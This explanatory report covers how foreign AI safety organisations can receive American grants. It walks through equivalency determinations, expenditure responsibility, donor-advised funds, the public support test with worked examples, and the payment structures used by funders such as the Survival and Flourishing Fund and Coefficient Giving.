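# Legal Forms, Fiscal Sponsorship and Cross-Border Tax Rules for Receiving AI Safety Grants

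## Who pays AI safety grants, and why does a border matter?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of its organisations are small non-profits that depend on grants, and a few donors supply most of the money. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) mentions employees of the leading AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation, Jaan Tallinn (an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype) and Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook). Much of this money is held in American foundations and charitable accounts, while the people seeking it work in Nairobi, Paris, Prague and Singapore as well as in California. US tax rules therefore affect the finances even of groups that have never filed a US tax return.

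The sums are growing. Tallinn's main funding round recommended $34.33 million in 2025, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts AI's share at about $29 million. Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). His projection covers all causes and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares, which Anthropic has since done.

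### How US tax law sorts funders

Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code exempts charities from income tax and lets them receive tax-deductible gifts. Each of these charities is either a public charity or a private foundation. A public charity gets its money from a broad public, or is an organisation that the law treats as public regardless of its funding, such as a school or a hospital. A private foundation, according to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), typically gets its money from one family or company and mostly makes grants instead of running programmes.

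A 501(c)(3) organisation is classed as a private foundation unless it shows that it qualifies as something else. Private foundations pay tax on their investment income, must distribute a certain amount each year and face strict limits on dealings with insiders. The IRS explains in *EO operational requirements* that these rules exist because a few people usually control a foundation, which leaves it "less open to public scrutiny" than a charity that must satisfy many donors.

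A donor-advised fund (DAF) is an account inside a public charity. Tax law calls that charity the "sponsoring organization", but this report calls it the "host charity" to avoid confusion with fiscal sponsorship, which is unrelated. The donor pays money in and deducts the whole gift that year, as the accounting firm EY (2023) explains. The host charity then has legal control of the money, and the donor may only advise on where it goes. For a wealthy donor, this comes close to owning a foundation with fewer rules. The IRS reports that some promoters abused DAFs by setting up accounts that produced doubtful deductions and private benefits for donors' families. In 2006, Congress added special taxes on improper payments from DAFs.

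### What changes at the border

According to the IRS, a private foundation that pays a foreign group need only keep proof of the group's status and of the payment if the agency has already recognised the group as a US public charity. Foreign organisations can apply for that status. Otherwise, the foundation can obtain an equivalency determination (ED), a good-faith finding that the group is equivalent to a US public charity, usually based on a tax practitioner's written advice. Or it can exercise expenditure responsibility (ER), which requires checks beforehand, a written agreement and reports on the spending.

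If a foundation does none of this, the tax code treats the grant as a taxable expenditure. The foundation owes tax on the grant, and so does any manager who knowingly and wilfully agreed to it. The grant also does not count towards the foundation's required annual distribution. To correct the mistake, the foundation has to recover as much of the money as it can, so its paperwork matters to the grantee too.

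The rules for DAFs are similar. Under the United States Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023), a payment from a DAF to any individual is taxable. A payment to an organisation must serve a charitable purpose, and the host charity must exercise ER unless the recipient is a public charity or falls under one of a few narrow exceptions. The host owes 20% of an improper payment, and a manager who knew it was improper owes 5%, up to $10,000 (rates in the 2023 edition). If a host sends $500,000 to a foreign research group with neither an ED nor ER, the host owes $100,000. A manager who knew the payment was improper owes the $10,000 maximum, since 5% would be $25,000.

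That part of the code does not mention EDs. The Treasury proposed rules in November 2023 that would let DAFs use the same ED procedure as private foundations, but had not finalized them by May 2026, according to *Proposed Rule*, a summary by the Council on Foundations, an association of US grantmakers. EY notes that taxpayers can rely on the proposed text in the meantime.

These rules don't single out foreign grants. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* makes clear that a private foundation also needs ER when it pays a company in Texas or an American social welfare organisation. The border matters because most foreign groups have no entry in the IRS database, and looking a charity up there is usually the only check Coefficient Giving makes when it funds a US charity. Without an entry, the funder has to assemble the proof itself (an ED) or supervise the money (ER). It also has to screen the foreign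 group's leaders and key staff against US sanctions lists. One shortcut is that, for a private foundation's grants, the IRS treats an instrumentality of a foreign government like a public charity, which may cover some state universities.

An American intermediary is appealing because a foundation or DAF needs neither an ED nor ER to pay an ordinary US public charity. The charity can then support work abroad from its general funds without facing either of these taxes, as long as it keeps real control of the money.

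### Who advises and who pays

A group seeking a grant may deal for months with staff at an organisation that never sends it any money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, works this way. Its main donors are Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who accounted for most of its grantmaking, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, a 2025 account of its structure. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that the couple decided against hiring staff at their own foundation, Good Ventures. They instead worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to create a separate project whose research and recommendations other donors could also use.

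The staff who investigate grants now work at a company, Coefficient Giving LLC. As Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* explains, the company generally pays no grants directly. It approves a grant conditionally and then sends a formal recommendation to another body, which runs its own legal checks and takes its own decision. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* and its guidance for grantees name several such bodies:

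- DAFs at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust, both outside institutions.
- The Good Ventures Foundation, the private foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz.
- Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc., a public charity within the Coefficient Giving group.
- The Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4), a class of non-profit with more freedom to lobby than a charity.

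It helps a grantee to know early which of these will pay. Coefficient Giving tells US non-profits that a grant from either DAF counts as public support in the test for remaining a public charity, while a grant from Good Ventures or the Action Fund does not, even if the donors and the recommendation are the same. The paperwork also depends on the payer. When the Silicon Valley Community Foundation exercises ER, it requires reports from the grantee, which Coefficient Giving's staff typically never see. Since a DAF cannot pay individuals without incurring tax, a grant to a lone researcher has to come from somewhere else.

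Formally, the payers decide entirely independently, and Coefficient Giving warns grantees that it cannot guarantee a grant until the payer has approved it. In practice, over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have received funding, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. The most likely legal obstacles are that the grantee is breaking a legal requirement or that US restrictions block grants to the country involved.

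The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which Tallinn gives, is even further removed from the payment. Despite its name, it describes itself as a website that organises materials for donations and as "not a grantmaking entity". Evaluators called Recommenders assess the applications, Tallinn decides how much he intends to give, and SFF publishes the result. Grants to charities may then have to wait for a DAF to complete its checks. Grants to companies come from the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, a public benefit corporation (a business with a stated social purpose) whose main client is Tallinn.

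The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a "receiving charity" beside each project, and the two names often differ. It recommended $369,000 for the ILINA Program, an AI governance group in Nairobi, with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in California as the receiving charity. It recommended $251,000 for OAISIS, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, through the German association Whistleblower Netzwerk. SaferAI in France ($311,000) and Stichting Legal Safety Lab in the Netherlands ($101,000) are listed as their own receiving charities. The German case shows that an intermediary need not be American. A German host spares OAISIS from setting up its own charity, but an American payer would still be funding a foreign grantee, which raises all the questions above. SFF also cautioned that some recommendations might never become grants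 if they proved too difficult or slow to arrange.

Newer schemes keep the same division of labour. Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* describes a platform that opened in 2026 and lets funders choose whose evaluations to follow. The platform expected to move about $20 million in its first round, and it accepts applications from non-profits, companies and individuals.

### Whom SFF can fund in 2026

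SFF's rules deserve a closer look because they show US charity law at work on a donor who is not American. For its 2026 round, in which it expected to distribute $20–40 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set these terms:

- **Non-profits** must already have charity status, or a host or fiscal sponsor that has it. They can be in any country except those that the US has declared foreign adversaries.
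- **Companies** must be in the US, the UK, Canada or Australia. They need to have incorporated already and to hold a company bank account. SFF may make an exception for a company elsewhere, but probably on stricter terms, such as a firmer commitment to open-source development, so that the spending looks responsible by the standards of US charity law.
- **Individuals** cannot receive a recommendation on their own. An independent researcher needs an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before applying.

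So a start-up in Toronto can apply in the ordinary way, a start-up in Berlin depends on an exception, and a researcher working alone in Bangalore has to find a sponsor first. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, can fund individuals. It does not require an organisation to have non-profit status, only to exist legally and have a bank account in its own name. An association whose charity application is pending could therefore be eligible for a grant from Coefficient Giving but need a sponsor to get one through SFF.

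### Legal form, home tax status and US treatment

Much confusion about cross-border grants comes from conflating a group's legal form, its home tax status and its US treatment. *Legal form* is what the group is under its own country's law, such as a Dutch *stichting* (foundation), a German registered association or a limited company. *Home tax status* is how its local tax authority has classified it. A stichting, for example, may or may not have ANBI status, the Dutch public-benefit status that usually brings tax exemption and makes gifts deductible. *US treatment* is how an American funder may classify the group when making a grant.

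A group can have a sound legal form and full recognition at home and still lack favourable US treatment. For example, a stichting with ANBI status is a valid foundation under Dutch law, and the Dutch tax authority has accepted that it serves the public. But the US definition of a private foundation also covers foreign organisations, and private foundations typically have a single dominant donor. If the stichting gets nearly all its income from one American family, an American funder may well conclude that it is not equivalent to a public charity. The ED then fails, and the funder has to use ER or pay someone else.

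An organisation with no charitable status anywhere, even a company, can receive American charitable money under ER if the project itself is charitable. An ED does not settle whether the recipient's own country will tax the grant, because it is a funder's finding for US purposes and does not bind foreign tax offices.

A foreign group without its own IRS recognition therefore has four main routes to American money. The funder can pay the group directly, using either an equivalency determination (ED) or expenditure responsibility (ER). The money can also go through a fiscal sponsor, which is an established charity that accepts funds for a project that lacks charitable status, or through a US affiliate, which is a separate American charity with ties to the foreign group.

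| Route | Who receives the funder's money | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalency determination (ED) | The foreign group | The foreign group, within the terms of the grant |
| Expenditure responsibility (ER) | The foreign group | The foreign group, for the agreed purpose only and under the funder's supervision |
| Fiscal sponsor | The sponsor | The sponsor, on behalf of the project |
| US affiliate | The affiliate | The affiliate's board, which decides whether to fund the foreign group |

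## What is an equivalency determination, and can an AI safety group pass it?

An equivalency determination (ED) gives a foreign group the most freedom of the four routes. Once a funder has made one, it can pay the group much as it would pay a US charity. The grant can cover general running costs, the group doesn't have to keep the money in a separate fund, and a private foundation can count the payment towards its required annual distribution.

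The funder has to conclude that the group would meet the US definition of a charity under section 501(c)(3) and would be a public charity instead of a private foundation. An AI safety non-profit can usually meet the first requirement if its founders drafted its statutes with care. The second is harder because it depends mostly on who funds the group, and the field has only a handful of large donors.

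Funders and their lawyers work from *Rev. Proc. 2017-53* (2017), a revenue procedure, which is a published statement of how the IRS will handle a matter. Following it is optional, because Treasury regulations allow any determination that a foundation makes in good faith. But if a foundation reasonably relies on written advice that meets the procedure's guidelines, the IRS will ordinarily accept that it acted in good faith. The host charities of donor-advised funds (DAFs) may use the same guidelines until the IRS issues newer guidance.

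### Who writes the advice?

A "qualified tax practitioner" must write the equivalency determination (ED). This means an attorney, a certified public accountant or an enrolled agent (a tax adviser licensed by the IRS). Attorneys and accountants need an American licence, so a Dutch law firm can't write an ED alone, although the American practitioner may rely on its opinion about Dutch law. The practitioner can be an employee of the funder, so a large foundation can produce its EDs in-house.

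Before 2015, a foundation could get the same protection from a sworn statement by the group itself. The Treasury ended that option. An officer of the group who knows the facts may still swear to them, but the practitioner has to apply the law and decide whether the group qualifies.

Under the IRS guidelines, a foundation cannot rely on a practitioner's advice if it knows, or should know, that the practitioner is ignorant of US charity law, or if it has reason to know that somebody left out relevant facts. For example, if a foundation's staff know that a group earns most of its income from commercial consulting, they can't withhold this and then rely on advice that describes the group as a research charity. The foundation must also keep a copy of the advice. In an audit, IRS examiners check whether a qualified practitioner prepared the ED, whether the information is current and whether the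 result seems reasonable.

### What the group has to show

The group supplies its articles, bylaws or other founding documents in English. It also describes in some detail its past, current and planned activities, how it carries them out, where its money comes from and what it spends the money on. The practitioner checks this against the requirements for an American charity.

The group's purposes must be charitable under US law, which includes scientific and educational work. Research on AI safety, courses for new researchers and public education about AI risks should all qualify. The founding documents must not expressly allow activities outside these purposes, except as an insubstantial part of the group's work. The group's actual activities matter too. A non-profit that mainly sells safety audits to AI companies at market rates could fail because it operates substantially for commercial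 purposes.

If the group closes, all its assets must go to another non-profit charity or to a government body for a public purpose. Either the group's governing documents or its country's law can guarantee this. If the law does, the practitioner attaches an English translation of it. Founders can save trouble later by including a clear dissolution clause when they first write the articles.

Nobody may own a share of the group's income or assets, and the group may not use its money to benefit private people or businesses. It can pay reasonable salaries and buy things at fair prices. For example, a research group could use grant money to pay its director a normal salary for building software, but it could not then give that software exclusively to the director's start-up.

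AI governance groups need to pay more attention to the limits on political work. The group must not take part in any campaign for or against a candidate for public office. Attempts to influence legislation can be only an insubstantial part of its work, and the IRS guidelines set no percentage for "insubstantial". US law also counts attempts to influence foreign legislation, so pressing members of the European Parliament to amend the AI Act can be lobbying, though publishing a balanced study of the act's effects generally is not. An association may fail even in a year when it does no lobbying if its statutes list "campaigning for legislation on AI" among its main objects.

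The practitioner must also discuss any organisation that controls the group or operates in connection with it, so a network of national chapters should expect to explain how its chapters are connected. The practitioner must verify in the advice that the US government has not designated the group as a terrorist organisation.

### How the public support test works

Some organisations, such as universities, count as public charities whatever their funding, so a safety research centre that is legally part of a university can skip the public support calculation. Foreign schools and universities must still show that they don't discriminate among students by race. Mondaq's *Treasury And IRS Issue Proposed Regulations On Racial Nondiscrimination Requirements* (2026) describes a September 2026 proposal to withdraw private schools' long-standing permission to run programmes that favour racial minorities.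 The ED guidelines borrow from the same American standard, so a final rule could affect some private universities abroad.

An independent AI safety group will usually have to pass the public support test. The practitioner adds up the group's support over five years and works out how much of it counts as public. The group passes if the public share is at least one-third.

Gifts from an individual, a company or a private foundation count only up to a cap of 2% of total support over the five years. Related donors, such as a married couple, share one cap. Money above the cap still counts toward total support, so a very large gift from one donor makes the test harder to pass. Grants from governments and from other publicly supported charities count in full. For EDs, the IRS extends this to foreign governments and foreign charities, so a British group can count in full a grant from a British government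 department or a broadly funded German charity.

A DAF belongs to its host charity, which is normally publicly supported, so the cap doesn't apply to its grants even when a single wealthy donor recommended them.

Suppose a group receives $2,000,000 over five years. One private foundation gives $1,200,000, a DAF gives $500,000, and 30 unrelated individuals give $10,000 each. The cap is 2% of $2,000,000, or $40,000. Now suppose the foundation gives the $500,000 directly and the DAF gives nothing.

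| Donor | Paid, with a DAF grant | Counts as public | Paid, without a DAF grant | Counts as public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | $1,200,000 | $40,000 | $1,700,000 | $40,000 |
| DAF | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 30 individuals | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,000,000** | **$840,000 (42%)** | **$2,000,000** | **$340,000 (17%)** |

The group has the same budget in both cases, and the money could come from the same family, but it passes only with the DAF grant. About $327,000 through the DAF would have been enough for it to pass, with the foundation paying the rest.

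A group funded entirely by donors who hit the 2% cap needs at least 17 of them, since 16 would bring its public support only to 32%. Few AI safety groups have 17 unrelated large donors. Those that don't can still pass if much of their money comes from DAFs, public charities or governments. Under the IRS guidelines, the distinction Coefficient Giving draws for US non-profits between its DAF grants and those from the Good Ventures Foundation also applies to foreign groups. If a group expects several years of support from one funder, its continued eligibility can depend on which account the grants come from.

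### What if a group gets less than a third?

A group with at least 10% public support can still pass under the "facts and circumstances" test. It must show that it is organised to attract money from the public and keeps trying to do so. Other evidence can include a board that represents the public and not just the main donors, a range of unrelated supporters, and services or research that the public can use. The further the group is above 10%, the less other evidence it needs.

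At 17%, the group in the example has a reasonable case if it runs a real fundraising programme and has an independent board. Its case would be much weaker if the foundation's family chose the board and the group never looked for other donors. The outcome depends on the practitioner's judgement, so a cautious funder may prefer another route.

A group that earns fees can instead try the calculation in section 509(a)(2) of the tax code, under which income from courses, conferences or research services can count as public support alongside gifts. But fees from any one customer count only up to $5,000 or 1% of the year's support, whichever is greater, and gifts from a "substantial contributor" don't count at all unless the contributor is one of certain kinds of public charity. This suits a training organisation with hundreds of paying students better than a laboratory with one large donor.

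Under the IRS guidelines, a DAF can also rely on an ED that a foreign group is equivalent to an operating foundation, which is broadly a private foundation that spends most of its income on running its own programmes instead of making grants. A foreign laboratory with one donor could meet that description even if it failed every version of the public support test. The DAF could then pay it without exercising expenditure responsibility (ER). A private foundation generally could not, because the only operating foundations it can fund without ER are a narrower class called exempt operating foundations.

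### Will DAF grants keep counting in full?

The DAF advantage looks like a loophole. In a 2017 notice, the IRS said that it and the Treasury were considering changing the public support calculation to stop people from using DAFs to get around the rules for private foundations. In *IRS Provides Some Limited Guidance on Donor Advised Funds*, the law firm Adler & Colvin gives the example of a charity with one donor, which is a private foundation if the donor pays it directly but a public charity if the same donor pays through a DAF.

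Ropes & Gray (2017), another law firm, explained that the idea was to treat a DAF grant as a gift from whoever had funded the account. All anonymous gifts would count as coming from one person. A host charity's grant would count without limit only if the host stated that the money had not come from a DAF, or that no donor had advised on it.

In the example above, such a rule would cut public support from 42% to 17% if the people behind the foundation also funded the DAF. If an unrelated person funded the DAF, that person would get a separate $40,000 cap and public support would fall to 19%. The group would fail the one-third test either way.

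The Treasury has not made this change. JD Supra reports that the Treasury added the public support project to its list of priorities in November 2022. The DAF regulations that the IRS (2023) proposed the following year dealt with taxes on improper payments. EY's *IRS and Treasury 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan includes various projects* (2025) reports that the public support project was no longer on the 2025–26 list and that it was unclear whether work on it would continue. The Treasury Department's *2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan* (2025) says that officials left off some older projects because those projects fell outside that year's priorities, and that they might reconsider some of them.

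The next list came out on September 29, 2026. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026) lists the items likely to matter to charities. None concerns public support, though one covers "certain donor advised fund arrangements" under the tax code sections on DAF payments and annual reporting. The Treasury can also add projects during the year. DAF grants therefore still count in full, and no change appears close, but a group whose status depends entirely on them has reason to look for other donors while the rule lasts.

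### New groups and expiry dates

Many AI safety groups are too young to have five years of accounts. The IRS lets such a group qualify if the practitioner finds that it can reasonably be expected to pass the test over its first five years, based on factors such as its early funding, fundraising plans and board make-up. This helps a start-up that has one founding grant and credible plans to find more donors.

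Advice stays current for up to two years, provided its facts come from the group's current or previous tax year and the relevant law has not changed. Once a group has a five-year record, passing the test covers the next two tax years. For example, a group with calendar-year accounts that passes on its 2021–25 figures is covered for 2026 and 2027.

The IRS's worked examples show how this plays out over a new group's life. Moved forward to the present, they go like this for a group founded in January 2026:

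- Advice from January 2026 supports grants in 2026 and 2027.
- Updated advice from May 2028 supports grants in 2028 and 2029.
- Advice from June 2030, still based on expectations for the first five years, supports grants in 2030 and 2031.
- In 2032 the funder needs actual results. If the group failed both the one-third test and the 10% alternative for 2026–30 and again for 2027–31, the funder can no longer treat it as a publicly supported charity.

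So a group with a narrow donor base can keep its ED until its seventh year. Whether a funder can pay the group may also depend on when the funder first asked. In the group's sixth year, a funder that holds advice from the fifth may be able to pay it, provided the funder has no information that undermines the advice. A new funder cannot pay the group if it first asks in the sixth year and learns that the group failed the test over its first five years.

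An established group that fails the test does not immediately lose its eligibility. Suppose it passed for 2020–24 but failed for 2021–25, perhaps because one foundation made an unusually large grant. The earlier result still covers 2025 and 2026. To qualify in 2027, the group would need to pass for 2022–26, which gives it most of a year to find other donors or ask the foundation to pay part of its next grant through a DAF.

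### NGOsource and the case of PauseAI Global

A funder can hire a law firm to write the advice, but many funders use NGOsource, a service run by the American non-profit TechSoup. The funder requests and pays for the equivalency determination. The foreign group then receives an online questionnaire by email. One of NGOsource's regional partners can help in a local language.

NGOsource's *Equivalency Determination*, a guide for grantees, advises groups to have their governing documents and five years of income records ready. Machine translations are acceptable if a reader can understand them. The group doesn't need audited accounts, but it must enter its income in the questionnaire by category and can't send its financial statements instead. A new group enters its actual income for any completed years and good-faith estimates for the rest of the five years. Some organisations, such as universities,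 skip the financial part.

If the group qualifies, NGOsource issues a certificate and keeps it in a shared repository, where other American funders can save money by buying a copy. NGOsource's *Guide to the Grantmaker Portal* (2021) lists a price of $250 for an existing certificate and $850 to renew an expired one. For a $500 rush fee, NGOsource promised to finish a new ED within four weeks, and it waived the fee if it missed the deadline. These prices may well have risen since.

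In 2021, a new ED normally took at least six weeks and a renewal at least four, while an existing certificate arrived within 24 hours. Coefficient Giving says its compliance work on a foreign non-profit takes 45 to 90 days, whether it uses an ED or ER, but can finish much sooner if it can buy a current certificate. The first American funder to request an ED therefore helps the group, because later funders get a faster and cheaper answer.

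An NGOsource certificate expires two years after the end of the last financial year for which the group supplied figures. One based on accounts to December 31, 2020 ran until December 31, 2022, no matter when in that period NGOsource finished the work. Most certificates have between a year and 18 months left when NGOsource issues them. A group that raises money from American foundations every year should therefore keep its income records in the right categories instead of rebuilding them each time.

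PauseAI Global, a Dutch organisation with ANBI status that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, holds an ED from NGOsource. PauseAI explains to donors that the ED lets American foundations and DAFs fund it efficiently, but that individual Americans who give to it directly get no tax deduction. It refers donors who want a deduction to PauseAI US, a separate American charity.

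PauseAI Global's ED is encouraging for other advocacy groups. NGOsource certifies that a group is equivalent to a public charity (or, in some cases, a government instrumentality), so it must have concluded that lobbying was at most an insubstantial part of PauseAI Global's work. Public campaigning about AI risk is evidently compatible with an ED. The case is weaker evidence about the public support test, because PauseAI began only in 2023 and probably qualified under the more lenient rule for new groups. PauseAI will face a harder test once it has five years of accounts.

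An old certificate also does not guarantee the next grant. NGOsource lets groups display a badge on their websites to show that they have an ED on file, but its *About* page for the badge warns that the badge has no legal force. It means only that the group once qualified, for a particular funder and period. A new funder still has to obtain a current determination.

### Does the test keep out sound charities?

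A former head of NGOsource argued in 2025 that it does. She knows better than most where applications fail, but her old job, which she disclosed in the article, may also bias her, since one of her proposals would give more weight to shared repositories like the one she ran.

Her clearest example is founders' capital. In several countries, people can set up a non-profit company by paying in a small sum, which the law treats as neither an investment nor a gift. The founders never receive dividends, but they get their money back if the company closes. She lists France, Germany, Greece, Lithuania, Jordan, Madagascar, Monaco and Palestine as having such structures. Jordan's 2007 rules for non-profit companies return the founders' capital on liquidation and send any remainder to a research fund or a similar non-profit body.

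This conflicts with the American requirement that *all* remaining assets go to charity. A non-profit company could spend millions on public-interest research and still fail because of a refund of a few thousand dollars that its founders never expect to receive. Founders can avoid this by giving up the refund in the articles, but only if local law allows it. This is worth checking before registering a German non-profit company, for example.

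She objects more broadly to the public support test. No other country uses it, so a foreign charity with one reliable donor has no local reason to look for more, and may think it wasteful to spend on fundraising. The calculation also relies on American income categories that don't match local accounts, and she considers it by far the most burdensome part of an ED, even for groups that pass easily. The results can be perverse, since a charity that volunteers have run for years without any income has 0% public support, a worse result than a charity with a single donor would get.

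Political repression can also prevent a group from getting an ED. After Uganda passed its Anti-Homosexuality Act in 2023, groups that served gay and transgender people lost their registration or could not renew it. Some continued as informal associations or ordinary companies, which are unlikely to qualify.

She proposes that the IRS use a new revenue procedure to relax the rules in several ways:

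- It could waive the public support test for foreign charities that American donors do not control, for example through a majority of the board.
- It could replace the test with a deadline for using the grant, such as three years.
- It could let funders make small unrestricted grants, perhaps up to $10,000 a year to each charity, on a reasonable belief that the money will serve charitable purposes.
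- It could let funders give weight to a group's record of handling earlier grants properly.

There is a serious case for keeping the test. A charity that needs many donors has to persuade many people that its work is worthwhile, whereas one with a single donor may end up serving that donor's interests. The test also makes it harder for wealthy families to move tax-exempt money between bodies they control without spending it on charity. Waiving the test only for foreign groups would give them an advantage over American charities, which might encourage people to set up abroad. She replies that American donors already have strong tax reasons to give at home, and that foreign charities gain nothing locally from tracking public support.

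Her control-based waiver deals well with money moving between related bodies, but less well with influence. A foundation that supplies 85% of a laboratory's budget can affect what the laboratory studies without a seat on its board, because it can decline to renew the grant. This is a real concern in AI safety, where a few donors support much of the field. A spending deadline would stop a group from hoarding the money but wouldn't reduce its dependence on the donor.

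The present test doesn't handle influence well either. As the worked example shows, a family can make a failing group pass by sending part of the same money through a DAF. The test therefore burdens groups that don't know about this option, while those with good advisers can often avoid the problem. Looking through DAFs to the original donors would make the test more consistent, but it would also shut out many groups that currently pass. Waiving the test for independently governed foreign charities would let more groups qualify. Her list has no specific remedy for the refund of founders' capital, although an exception there would be easier to defend, because the private benefit is tiny when the sum is nominal and the law sends everything else to charity.

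The items Nonprofit Law Blog highlights from the government's 2026–27 priorities include none of these changes. They do include new regulations on expenditure responsibility, which a funder must exercise when a group cannot get an ED.

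## How can a US funder pay a foreign group without an equivalency determination?

A US funder can pay a foreign group that has no equivalency determination (ED) by exercising expenditure responsibility (ER). The group doesn't have to be a charity or have the broad base of donors needed to pass the public support test, because the funder supervises the money instead of certifying the recipient. Funders don't have to try for an ED first, as the IRS confirmed in a letter that the Council on Foundations describes in *Equivalency Determination or Expenditure Responsibility*.

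*Reg. 53.4945-5 Grants to Organizations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the detailed rules for private foundations. A foundation must make "all reasonable efforts" to see that the group spends the grant on its stated purpose, but it is "not an insurer" of the group's conduct. If the foundation follows the procedure and the group still misuses the money, the foundation can usually avoid tax by responding properly.

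### The steps in order

The foundation first looks into the group's history, its managers and their track record. It has to learn enough to assure a reasonable person that the group will use the grant properly. How much it must check depends on the grant's size and purpose and on any past dealings with the group. In one example in the regulations, a new organisation has never managed a grant, and one of its officials has a criminal conviction. The foundation checks police records, interviews the official's probation officer and concludes that the team is well suited to the work, which is enough. In another, the foundation relies on the group's good reputation and a satisfied earlier funder. A young AI safety group can therefore qualify, and a reference from a previous funder may save it time.

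Next, an officer, director or trustee of the group signs a written agreement that states the purpose of the grant. The group must promise to:

- repay any money that it doesn't use for that purpose;
- report each year on its spending and progress;
- keep records and let the funder see its books at reasonable times;
- keep the money out of lobbying, election campaigns, voter registration drives and anything non-charitable;
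- follow the US rules for foundations if it uses the money to make grants of its own.

The agreement can express these restrictions in terms that suit the group's legal system. According to the IRS's *Grants by private foundations*, an affidavit or a lawyer's opinion that those terms match the American restrictions is ordinarily enough. But the agreement must still contain the promises themselves. In *Mannheimer Charitable Trust v. Commissioner*, which the IRS cites in its guide for examiners, a foundation's paperwork for its grants to two other foundations lacked these promises, and the Tax Court held that the grants were taxable.

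The group may also have to keep the grant separate from its other funds. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires this of grantees that are not 501(c)(3) charities, for as long as any of the grant is unspent. A foreign group is exempt if a manager of the foundation reasonably judges that it meets the 501(c)(3) definition, even if it is not a public charity. So a charitable laboratory that failed its equivalency determination only because it has one donor may not need a separate fund, while a company would. Many funders are likely to ask for one anyway, since the Council on Foundations lists a separate account as a standard step.

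The group then reports at the end of each of its accounting years until it has spent the whole grant. Suppose a group in Prague with calendar-year accounts receives $300,000 in October 2026 and spends the last of it in March 2028. It owes reports for 2026 and 2027, and a final report soon after its 2028 accounting year closes. The final report must cover all its spending from the grant, including salaries and travel. The foundation doesn't have to verify the reports unless it has reason to doubt them.

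Finally, the foundation reports the grant to the IRS on Form 990-PF, its annual return. The foundation gives the grant's amount and purpose, what the group has spent so far, the dates of the group's reports and whether it knows of any misuse. It must repeat this every year while any money or report is outstanding, and it must report by the return's due date. In 1977, the IRS ruled that a grant was still taxable when a foundation had left it off its return and added it in an amended return after the due date.

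### What a mistake costs

If a foundation misses one of these steps, it owes a tax of 20% of the grant, according to the IRS. A manager who knowingly, wilfully and without reasonable cause agreed to the improper payment owes 5%, up to $10,000. If the foundation doesn't correct the mistake in time, it owes a further 100%. A manager who refuses to agree to the correction owes 50%, up to $20,000. These rates have applied since 2006, when Congress doubled the initial taxes.

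For the $300,000 grant to the Prague group, the foundation would initially owe $60,000, and another $300,000 if it never corrected the mistake. The manager would owe $10,000, because the 5% tax would come to $15,000 but is capped at $10,000, and another $20,000 if they refused to cooperate. Managers can protect themselves by getting a lawyer's reasoned written opinion beforehand.

A missing report is easier to correct because the foundation can obtain it late. If the group never sends the report, the IRS accepts that the foundation has corrected the problem as long as it made all reasonable efforts to get the report, told the IRS it was missing, and found on investigation that the group had not diverted any money.

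The group can move money between budget lines without misusing the grant if the spending still fits the grant's purpose and terms. But if the Prague group spent $40,000 on an unrelated project, the foundation would have to try to recover the money or get it restored. It would have to sue if necessary, unless it had little chance of collecting. It would also have to stop further payments until the group promised not to do it again and took "extraordinary precautions". If the foundation did neither, it could owe tax on the $40,000 and on any later payments to the group. After a second diversion, it could not resume payments until the money had also been recovered or restored.

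The United States Code requires the host charity of a donor-advised fund (DAF) to exercise ER under the same section of the law, so the steps are largely the same. The initial tax rates are also the same, but the section on improper DAF payments contains no additional 100% tax.

Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give and runs a DAF programme, uses ER both for foreign groups and for American recipients that are not charities. In 2022, one of its funds paid Vox Media, a private American company, to report on a conference about the Biological Weapons Convention. Founders Pledge's *Impact-first grant-making* explains that its staff examined the project budget and planned spending to make sure the money would serve a charitable purpose. An AI safety company whose research project benefits the public could seek a grant on the same basis.

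### What ER means for the group

ER money is usually restricted to a project, but the Code of Federal Regulations also allows ER grants for "general support", provided that the group uses all of the money for charitable purposes. A purely charitable group can therefore ask for help with rent and salaries. It would still have to report until it had spent the whole grant, and many funders prefer an ED for this kind of grant.

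Coefficient Giving requires grantees with restricted grants to return any money they have not spent or formally committed, such as through a signed contract, by the end date, unless it approves an extension. Costs from before the start date do not count as grant spending, so a group that hires a researcher early has to pay their wages from other funds until that date.

For policy groups, the ban on lobbying is probably the biggest drawback of an ER grant. A think tank in Brussels could not spend any of the grant on pressing for changes to the EU's AI Act. It would need other money for that, and accounts that show which money paid for what. A public charity has more freedom. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a foundation's general-support grant to a public charity is not taxable as lobbying money if the foundation has not earmarked it for lobbying. The regulations treat a grant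 made under an ED as a grant to a public charity, so a think tank with an ED should have the same freedom, within the ED's own limit on lobbying.

Another option is a funder outside these rules, such as the Coefficient Giving Action Fund. Coefficient Giving says its network of payers can support projects that involve lobbying.

The rule on onward grants can apply to groups that train new researchers. A group that pays stipends to fellows from an expenditure responsibility (ER) grant may have to follow the special US rules on foundation grants to individuals. If it passes money to other organisations, it may have to exercise ER over them too. A group that mainly makes grants therefore has a strong reason to seek an equivalency determination.

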